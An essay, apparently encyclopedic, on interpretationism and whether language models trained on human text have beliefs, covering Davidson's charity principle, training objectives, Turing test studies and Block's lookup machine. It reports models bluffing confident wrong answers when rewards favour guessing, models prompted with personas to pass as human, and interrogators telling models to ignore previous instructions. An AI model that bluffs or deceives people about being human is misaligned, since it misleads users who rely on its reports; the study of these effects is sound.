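# Language models that imitate human text and the over-attribution of belief

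## Reading beliefs from behaviour, and the problem of text-trained models

Interpretationism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can explain well by attributing them. The simplest version requires nothing else, such as a particular kind of brain or an inner sentence that stands for each belief. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the theory's best-known forms in the 1970s and 1980s.

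Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a problem for the theory that beliefs can be read from behaviour. They learn from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people expressing their beliefs, and they produce more text of the same sort. Someone who reads this output as they would a letter or an email will attribute many beliefs to the model. The worry is over-attribution, which means crediting a system with beliefs it lacks, or with more human-like beliefs than it has. This could be a worry about the theory itself or only about hasty interpreters, and the two call for different replies.

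### Belief, desire and the radical interpreter

Belief and desire are the standard examples of what philosophers call propositional attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that a person who thinks that 2+2=4 has the attitude of belief towards that proposition, while a person who wants Australia to win the Ashes has the attitude of desire towards another. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having one as a goal. A belief also does not have to be active, because people still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep.

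A desire and a belief together explain an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. If either attitude were missing, the movement of her finger would make no sense. Davidson added that the pair causes the action, so he did not regard talk of belief as mere shorthand for bodily movement.

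Davidson used a thought experiment, which he called radical interpretation, to examine how an interpreter could work out someone's attitudes. The interpreter starts with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks. She cannot tell what the speaker's words mean until she knows what he believes, and she cannot tell in any detail what he believes until she knows what his words mean. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, proposed that she begin only with which sentences the speaker holds true. Someone's holding a sentence true is, in Davidson's phrase, "the vector of two forces": what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. The interpreter observes only their combined effect and has to infer both from it.

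The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* goes through the procedure with an example from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" The interpreter notes that this speaker held "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in view. After enough observations like this one she generalises: speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then takes the generalisation as support for a claim about meaning, which has this form:

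"Gavagai!" is true when speaker *x* says it at time *t* if and only if a rabbit is visible to *x* at *t*.

The last step goes from what speakers accept to what would make their sentence true. It is safe only if speakers are usually right about rabbits, which the interpreter has to assume because the observations don't establish it.

### The principle of charity

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer attributions that make a system mostly rational and mostly right. The principle has two parts. Coherence means assuming that the speaker's beliefs are logically consistent and fit with the rest of what the speaker says and does. Agreement, which Davidson called correspondence, means assuming that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position, especially about things in plain view.

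Davidson argued that interpreters have to follow the principle of charity, so its name is misleading in suggesting generosity. If the speaker might be wrong about anything at all, the interpreter cannot match any sentence to any circumstance, and so cannot tell even what the speaker is wrong about. The interpreter can make sense of a disagreement only by assuming that the two of them agree about much else.

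The principle of charity still allows an interpreter to attribute false beliefs to a speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common summary that the interpreter should simply maximise agreement. If what she knows of the speaker's history and psychology makes a false belief the more reasonable attribution, she should attribute it. She has the least freedom to do this when the speaker reports what is in front of his eyes, and more when his opinions are further removed from what they can both see.

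Davidson gives the example of a companion who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". (Both are two-masted boats, but the smaller mast is in a different place.) If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" in an unusual way than to have misidentified the boat.

Mira is at a market stall where parsley and coriander lie side by side. She points at the parsley and says, "That coriander looks fresh." She says that nobody can make tabbouleh without coriander, although the usual herb is parsley. Then she says that parsley tastes of soap, a common complaint about coriander. Finally, she smells both bunches and buys the parsley. Her behaviour can be interpreted in two ways.

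| What Mira says or does | If she uses the words as others do | If she has the two words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "That coriander looks fresh" (pointing at parsley) | She mistakes parsley for coriander | She sees that the parsley looks fresh |
| "You can't make tabbouleh without coriander" | She has the recipe wrong | She has the recipe right |
| "Parsley tastes of soap" | She has an odd reaction to parsley | She has a common reaction to coriander |
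| Smells both, buys the parsley | She buys the herb she dislikes | She buys the herb she wants |

Both columns fit the three sentences. The swapped-words reading already does better on agreement, because the other column has Mira misidentifying a herb in good light and getting a recipe wrong. It also makes her purchase coherent. If she means by "parsley" what everyone else means, she has just smelled a herb she cannot stand and paid for it. Her nose might have failed her, but that explanation is strained because she is supposed to know the herb by its flavour. If she swaps the words, she has one odd verbal habit and everything else makes sense.

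The interpreter would have to reconsider this result if Mira came back an hour later to complain that the stall had sold her parsley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any particular attribution can be revised in this way, but charity itself cannot, since every revision relies on it. In both columns, the interpreter assumed that Mira has beliefs and used charity to decide which ones.

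### From a method to a theory

Someone could accept this method for finding out what a person believes and still think that belief itself is a further fact, hidden in the brain. Interpretationists tie belief more closely to interpretation. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, part of what makes something a belief is that anyone who attributes it must respect norms of rationality across the whole of a person's actions and utterances. If an interpreter cannot find enough consistency in some behaviour, they should conclude that there is nothing there to interpret.

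Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the theory as a biconditional: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has such states explains its behaviour well. The "only if" half denies these states to any system whose behaviour the hypothesis does not explain well. Language models challenge the "if" half, which makes explaining the behaviour well sufficient for having the states.

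An interpretationist can accept that there is sometimes more than one correct list of a person's beliefs. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations could fit all the evidence equally well, and compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The pattern that the good interpretations have in common is what is real.

Dennett reached a similar position by thinking about prediction. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or by assuming it will work as its makers designed it to. One can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. In an early example, a chess-playing computer, hardly anyone could predict the next move from the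 circuitry, but a decent player can often predict it by working out the best move. On Dennett's view, a system is a believer if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and across a wide range of circumstances, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has beliefs.

Dennett therefore applied the idea to animals and machines as well as people, whereas Davidson thought that fine distinctions between beliefs require speech that someone can interpret. A system with fluent speech meets, or at least appears to meet, that requirement.

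Chalmers groups Davidson and Dennett together as broadly behaviourist, in contrast with David Lewis, whose version of radical interpretation gives the interpreter every physical fact about the person. This is a little too simple for Davidson, whose interpreter cannot look inside the speaker's head but needs to observe the speaker's surroundings as well as the speaker's behaviour. Part of the principle of charity is to assume that the speaker mostly agrees with her, and she can't apply that assumption without seeing what the speaker is responding to, such as a rabbit. With a system that only exchanges text, there may be no surroundings that both parties can observe.

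### Language models and the argument against charity

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given all the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" should get a very high probability. To generate text, the system samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict mostly human text, often trillions of words of it, which leaves it good at continuing a document but poor at following instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples, ratings or checkable tasks, which turns it into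 an assistant.

The case against charity can now go into three lines.

1. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity attributes beliefs and desires wherever doing so makes behaviour come out coherent and mostly reasonable.
2. Training on human text produces coherent and mostly reasonable verbal behaviour, whatever lies behind that behaviour.
3. So an interpreter who follows the principle of charity attributes beliefs to text-trained models too easily.

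Each line of argument is open to challenge. A follower of Davidson can object to the first that radical interpretation begins with sentences a speaker holds true, not with bare strings of words, and that holding true is already an attitude. Davidson conceded this but thought it harmless, because we can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means or which belief lies behind it. That seems fair for people, but whether a language model holds anything true is a large part of what is in dispute. An interpreter who treats every sentence of output as one the model accepts has assumed a good deal before applying the principle of charity.

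The phrase "whatever lies behind" is important in the second line because it leaves open what produces the text. Training might well have produced states that deserve to be called beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it learned by predicting tokens. The premise requires only that the text would sound reasonable whether or not the model had beliefs. Even this is contestable, because someone might hold that no system without beliefs could keep up such text across enough topics and follow-up questions.

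The phrase "too easily" in the conclusion implies that an attribution can go beyond the facts about what the system believes, so the argument presupposes that those facts could differ from the best interpretation. A committed interpretationist denies this. On this view, if charity, applied to everything a model does and would do, yields a stable set of beliefs, then the model has those beliefs and the interpreter has made no mistake. The critic therefore needs either an independent reason to think that the beliefs are missing, or a reason to think that interpreters are considering far less than everything the model does and would do.

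### The constitutive and evidential questions

Those two needs correspond to two questions. The constitutive question is whether the full pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. The evidential question is how far the observed behaviour supports the claim that a system has a belief.

An objection can succeed on the constitutive question and fail on the evidential one. Ned Block tried to describe a possible machine that behaves in every respect like a believer but plainly believes nothing, using the example of a device that converses by looking up stored replies. If the example works, belief does not consist in behaviour, but behaviour might still be excellent evidence of belief. Similarly, fire does not consist in smoke, but smoke is good evidence of fire because the things that make smoke without fire are rare.

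An interpreter can also attribute too much. An actor who has rehearsed a surgeon's lines may convince a visitor for ten minutes that he knows how to remove an appendix. The visitor's mistake doesn't refute interpretationism, because the visitor had poor evidence. The full pattern of behaviour includes what the actor would do with a scalpel, which would show that he doesn't know how to operate. If fluent text from a language model is like the actor's ten minutes, an interpreter who relies on it is wrong by interpretationism's own standard.

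The two questions are separate, but any actual judgement about a model involves both. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, discuss cases in which language models seem to use newly invented names for newly created things. They argue that beliefs, desires and intentions explain these cases better than the view that a model only passes on existing text, as a library does. They offer the cases as evidence of such states to anyone who has some confidence in interpretationism, even without being certain that it is true.

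Someone who has seen a sample of a model's behaviour can combine three probabilities, each conditional on that sample, to judge how likely the model is to have beliefs. Let *p* be their confidence that interpretationism is true. Let *q* be the probability that the model's wider behaviour fits the pattern of a believer, if interpretationism is true. Let *r* be the probability that the model has beliefs if interpretationism is false. The overall probability that the model has beliefs is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

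Imaginary machines like Block's are a reason to lower *p*. Even if *p* were zero, *r* would remain, and for a human neighbour *r* is close to one whichever theory of belief is right. The objection that a model has learned to sound like the people who wrote its training text affects *q* and *r*, and someone could accept it fully without changing *p*.

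## How training on human text produces reasonable-sounding output

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity looks for agreement and coherence. The output of language models has a good deal of both, partly because pretraining minimises the model's error in predicting human text.

### The training objective

In pretraining, developers give the network a stretch of text and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. They then adjust the network so that this token would have had a higher probability. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write for whole texts:

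L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution that the training texts come from, p̂ is the model's own distribution, and E is the average over texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss has one term for each token:

L(p̂) = E[−Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

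The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss, from nothing at probability one to a large amount near probability zero.

Suppose that the answer to a certain question is "yes" in 70% of the texts that contain it and "no" in the other 30%, and that the model gives "yes" the probability *s*. Its average loss on this token is −0.7 log *s* − 0.3 log(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* is 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is then about 0.61, compared with 0.69 when *s* is 0.5 and 0.76 when *s* is 0.9. When *s* is 1, the loss is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an answer that appears in 30% of the texts.

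The same holds for whole texts, because the loss splits into two parts:

L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p‖p̂)

The first part, the entropy H(p), is the unpredictability of the texts themselves, which no model can remove. The second part measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So a model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the training distribution after every possible opening, including how common each view is where authors disagree.

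No real model matches the distribution of human text exactly, which Kalai and colleagues point out would take a prohibitive amount of data. They show that the training loss pushes models towards a weaker property, calibration, which means that the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

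### What the output inherits

Most of what people write about everyday matters is true, so a model that predicts their writing well will mostly produce true statements about those matters. But it learns to reproduce whatever people commonly write, whether or not it is true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) separated truth from frequency by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the same model gave it 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed close to 50%. One false rule of a different construction was an exception, at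 56%. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model gave the error the higher probability in 90% of cases.

Because a language model is trained to imitate human text, it repeats a common and consistent mistake about as easily as it repeats a truth. An interpreter who shares the mistake will count it as agreement.

Language models produce coherent text because each document they train on usually has one author, or a few who agree. People rarely assert something and then deny it in the next sentence, so a model lowers its loss by staying consistent with what came before. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines a text that begins by giving the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some ability to predict what else a person with that opinion would think, even though the opinion is false and rare.

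Models also learn from human text how people express reasons and wants. In human writing, what follows "because" usually supports what came before it. A letter that describes a broken kettle usually goes on to request a refund, and a model that continues the letter will produce that request too. The interpreter then finds a belief (the kettle is broken) and a desire (to have the money back) that fit together. Andreas attributes this fit to how people write: their beliefs and desires give rise to intentions to communicate, which give rise to text. The model is trained only on the text, but the attitudes behind it help make it predictable.

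### One transcript and a hundred transcripts

Take a corpus in which 70% of authors assert *p*, "The river has flooded", and then its consequence *q*, "The ford is too deep to cross". The other 30% deny both. The ideal predictor has these probabilities:

P(*p*) = 0.7 and P(*q* | *p*) = 1

P(not-*p*) = 0.3 and P(not-*q* | not-*p*) = 1

Each transcript is generated independently of the others. The second sentence always follows from the first or fits with it, so every transcript is coherent. An interpreter who reads only one transcript will most likely see the flood and the deep ford, and will attribute a belief in both. If she reads one of the other transcripts instead, she will attribute the opposite beliefs on equally good grounds.

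Suppose an interpreter has 100 transcripts, of which about 70 assert *p*, that the river has flooded, and 30 deny it. A better explanation than belief is that the system writes as one or other kind of author would, and that the system as a whole has no view about the river. (Whether a character within one transcript has a view is a separate matter.) Attributing a belief in *p* would leave the 30 denials unexplained. Attributing 70% confidence doesn't fit either, because a person that confident would say that the river has probably flooded, rather than assert it in seven conversations and deny it in the next three. Nor did the system change its mind, since it learned nothing between transcripts. An interpretationist should therefore prefer the explanation without a belief, because interpretationism attributes beliefs based on the full pattern of behaviour.

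A worse predictor, one that learns how common each sentence is but ignores what came before, would also report a flood in 70 of 100 transcripts. But 42 of the 100 would pair a flood with a shallow ford, or no flood with a deep one (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42), and an interpreter would soon notice that something was wrong. Two transcripts picked at random from the ideal predictor disagree with each other with the same probability, 42%. Better prediction removes the contradictions within each transcript but leaves the disagreement between transcripts, which someone reading a single conversation can't see. Even five fresh conversations will all agree about 17% of the time.

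Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single imaginary author who accepted one set of propositions, a second set, or both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small language model on the documents without labelling the authors. Of the documents the model produced, 31% fitted an author who accepted the first set, 33% fitted one who accepted the second, and 36% fitted only one who accepted both. Andreas could also identify the type of author from the model's internal state halfway through a document, with 98% accuracy. He concluded that the model as a whole was clearly not an agent with a coherent belief about its toy world, though it could act like one.

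Larger models that have had only pretraining, known as base models, match the spread of human opinion more roughly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of human answers to 59 economic questions from an American survey with the spread of answers from three base models and their post-trained versions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the base models averaged 0.26 and the post-trained versions 0.42. Dividing the probability evenly among the four possible answers scored 0.27, so the base models barely beat an even split on this measure, although they did much better on one that gives credit for near misses.

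### What post-training changes

The post-trained versions did worse because post-training is not meant to preserve the spread. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, developers train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward. People tend to prefer replies that strike them as sensible, so the training selects directly for what a charitable interpreter looks for. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*:

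π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Training multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward *r*. The number β sets how strongly training shifts these probabilities away from the base model's.

In the river example, suppose that raters slightly favour transcripts that announce a flood, by a reward of 0.1. The model then announces a flood in 86 of 100 fresh transcripts when β is 10, and in more than 99 when β is 50. If the raters had favoured the denial by the same amount, a β of 50 would leave fewer than 2 announcements in 100, even though 70% of the original authors reported a flood. Either way, fresh conversations now agree with one another, so an interpreter who samples a hundred of them will find what looks like a settled opinion.

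A preference that a model learns in training can resemble a settled opinion in some ways but not others. Dierking and colleagues used everyday two-answer dilemmas to train three models towards one side of value questions, for example towards individualism and away from collectivism. When trained on chosen answers, the models soon picked the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the training had left out. That generality is part of what one would expect of a real value. But the models also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to it, whereas a person with firm individualist views can usually still say what a collectivist would do.

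However, when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of the survey's respondents gave each answer, the post-trained versions generally did better than the base models. A post-trained model may therefore give the same answer every time and still estimate fairly well how many people would give a different one, as an opinionated but well-informed person can.

Besides ratings, developers also use rewards from tasks with answers that a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a test. These rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, even if it looks like nothing a person would write. Suppose that the base model gives the correct answer to a hard sum only 1% of the time, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 10, the formula raises the probability of the correct answer to above 99%. (If the base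 model never gives the correct answer, the probability stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the base model's probability.) A model trained this way can become reliable where most of the people who wrote its training text were not, and its agreement with a well-informed interpreter then has a source other than imitation.

Kalai and colleagues give a small example of how reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D.

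Checkable rewards can also encourage bluffing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models have this flaw. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Each reply reads like a report of something the model believes, but comparing the three shows that it isn't.

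### Why "it only predicts words" does not follow

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the redescription fallacy, which is inferring everything a model does from how it learned. The first is forgetting that post-training optimises the model for other things. The second is treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. They had stated the fallacy more broadly in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), where it also covers dismissing a model because its operations are "merely" statistics or linear algebra.

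The training loss depends on the model only through the probabilities it outputs. Two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, however different they are inside. The loss therefore can't be used to determine whether a network gets its results from stored phrases (though its limited capacity would restrict how many it could store) or by working out what the author thinks.

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a reviewer liked the product. That unit also predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

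Language models can also learn to separate true statements from false ones because this helps them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that pairs of false statements appeared together in a set of news articles about twice as often as expected by chance, so recognising that a text is unreliable helps to predict the rest of it. They trained a very small network on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The network first memorised the facts. Later it developed an internal state that separated true first statements from false ones, and it became more confident in its prediction of the second fact when the first was true. The training data had no labels for truth. In this experiment, "true" meant only the answer that usually appeared in that data.

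Predicting one word at a time is also less strange than it sounds. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a rule that gives the probability of each word from the words before it, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. What the predicted words accomplish also depends on the system around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, in which the predicted text includes queries to genetics databases and the results feed into later predictions. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genetics test on which models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

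The training objective still affects a model's behaviour. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces several weaknesses, including imperfect performance on tasks as simple as forming acronyms, to the task of prediction and the text that models train on. Facts about training can therefore be evidence of what a model is likely to get wrong, but they don't show that it has no beliefs. Rejecting that inference leaves the question of belief open, since a unit that tracks a reviewer's opinion doesn't show that the network has an opinion of its own.

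### How well the imitation works on people

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first reported in 2025) ran this game with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators messaged the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

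| Machine | Persona? | Time limit | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
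| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real human more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. The 15-minute games, with a new group of 205 participants, suggest that the result did not depend on interrogators being rushed. The persona mattered a great deal, possibly because post-training makes a model sound like a helpful assistant, and strangers chatting online don't usually sound like that.

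Interrogators used small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces. An interrogator who concludes from such answers that she is talking to a tired student will also credit the model with beliefs about classes it doesn't take.

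Later results vary by setting. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with much less training text. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. People do better with other formats. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) identified the human group discussion 61% of the time, and human judges of spoken dialogue in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time.

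The outcome also depends on what the judge is trying to do. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and argues that a model may pass with an ordinary user who is not looking for differences and fail with an expert who is. The games offer some support for this. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried either, and it is unclear whether these tricks exposed the models or whether the better interrogators happened to use them.

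## Block's lookup machine as a counterexample to interpretationism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that his lookup machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed and still have no thoughts. He designed the example so that it would not depend on anyone's skill at telling machines from people, since a machine that fools one judge for five minutes may fail with a better judge or a longer conversation.

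### How the machine works

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite. He imagines a very large team going through all of them and keeping those in which the second person's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the team would probably need to have a particular person in mind. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions at a teletype at his request.

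The machine holds these conversations on tape and uses them as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

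The machine continues this way until the hour is up. Suppose it says early on that Bertha's husband is called Herb, and the interrogator asks for his name twenty minutes later. Every stored conversation that matches the exchange so far contains the earlier answer, and the team has already removed those in which a later answer contradicts it for no reason. The machine therefore stays consistent about Herb just by matching and printing.

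Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the interrogator might begin with, then one reply to each thing she might type next, and so on. This version is smaller because conversations with the same beginning share a branch.

Both versions would be impossibly large. Block takes an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of strings is:

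(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

In the tree, only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, which reduces the number of complete branches to 10⁷⁵⁰, still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more detailed count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He allowed inputs of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and got about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. After fifty turns, the number of entries has more than 17,000 digits.

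### From intelligence to belief

Block argued against a behavioural account of intelligence, on which to be intelligent is to have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than cleverness. He used the word "capacity" to make the account as strong as he could, since a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to play dumb, still has the capacity. The account also seems safe from the familiar example of an actor who shows every sign of pain but feels none, because it is hard to see how anyone could fake thinking perfectly without thinking.

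Block's lookup machine appears to be a counterexample to interpretationism. It has the capacity to reply sensibly, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that psychologism is true, meaning that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

Psychologism excludes only processing that is too poor to count as thinking, so a thinker need not work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps they translate sentences into a logical notation before drawing inferences, while we infer directly from the sentences. Denying that they think would be chauvinism. Block admits that he cannot say much about what richer processing involves, but he doesn't think he has to, since someone can reject a definition of life that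 makes paper clips alive without having a better one.

Block believed that older objections had already refuted behaviourism about belief and desire. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one in front of her only if she knows what it is and doesn't mind owing the giver a favour. No single desire therefore has its own characteristic behaviour. But interpretationists agree with this, because they attribute beliefs and desires together. The lookup machine is a greater threat to them than the ice cream is. To turn it into an argument against interpretationism, a critic needs four premises:

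- The machine is possible in whatever sense matters to the theory.
- Its behaviour fits the full pattern of a believer, which includes much more than an hour of typing.
- The best interpretation of this behaviour attributes beliefs to the machine.
- The machine has no beliefs.

If all four are true, a system can meet the interpretationist's condition for belief and believe nothing.

### Echoes, and the machine that nobody made

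Block first argues that the machine has no thoughts by pointing to where its replies come from. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. His brilliant play is no evidence of his own intelligence, and neither is the trick, which he got from a comic book.

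Block also compares the lookup machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. Nobody would say that the radio itself has the capacity to reply, because that person has to hear each question. The influence of the lookup machine's programmers ends before the questioning starts, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine, and the machine, unlike the radio, is a counterexample to the behavioural account.

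Block attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its elementary information processing, although both comparisons suggest that the trouble is copying. In his sixteenth note, he imagines the same machine coming into existence by a cosmic accident, with the same strings on its tape but no programmers. Its replies would not echo anyone, but Block holds that it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Copying only explains how such simple processing can produce such impressive replies.

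The accidental machine makes Block's position clearer but harder to defend. A defender can no longer point to people who did the thinking, as with the original machine, and can rely only on the judgement that matching and printing are too simple to count as thought.

The note also limits how critics of language models can use Block's argument. On his account, a system can learn from what people wrote and still be intelligent. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do even though they owe a lot to their parents. The critic would have to show that a model's processing is elementary, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats this as a question to settle by examining how models learn and how they work internally.

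### Accepting that the machine has beliefs

An interpretationist can deny the last premise and say that the machine does believe things. McDermott gives an argument for taking this seriously. Suppose that an ordinary program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to have beliefs. It keeps a store of what it believes, reads a question, works out a reply, updates the store and waits for the next question. Another program, of the kind that rewrites software to make it run faster, could then transform it without changing any of its replies:

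1. It gives the program a separate branch for every question that the interrogator could type.
2. The question in each branch is now fixed, so it works out the reply in advance and leaves only an instruction to print it.
3. It repeats this for the next question within each branch, until the hour runs out.

The end product is a lookup table that no longer has a store of beliefs, because every reply that depended on the store is already in the table. "Herb" appears in every branch where someone has asked the name of Bertha's husband. McDermott can find no plausible point at which the program would have lost its beliefs. He also thinks people dismiss the machine because they picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, when they should be comparing a person with the whole table.

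A series of small steps can remove something even when no single step does, just as losing one hair at a time can leave a person bald. The second step also has a more specific problem. To work out Bertha's reply to a known question from a known store of beliefs, the rewriting program has to carry out the operations that the original program would have carried out. If those operations amount to thinking, the thinking happened during the rewriting, and the table is a record of it. McDermott disqualifies a table that actors produced by playing out every conversation, because the interrogator would really be talking to the actors after a delay. He calls the rewriting mindless, but his objection to the actors seems to apply to it too.

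An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs without relying on McDermott's argument. This would mean disagreeing with almost everyone's first reaction to the example, but that may not be a serious problem, since few people have reliable intuitions about objects larger than the universe. Block concedes that intuitions about strange minds are easy to manipulate, so he tries to trace this one to a definite source, the simplicity of the processing.

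### Denying that an impossible machine matters

Perhaps a theory of belief can ignore the machine if physics rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* considers a similar reply on behalf of Turing, that a lookup machine may be logically possible, but the laws of nature prevent anyone from building one, so passing the test might still guarantee intelligence in a universe like ours. The entry notes that this reply is incomplete, because excluding lookup tables does not exclude every other way of simulating intelligence without having it.

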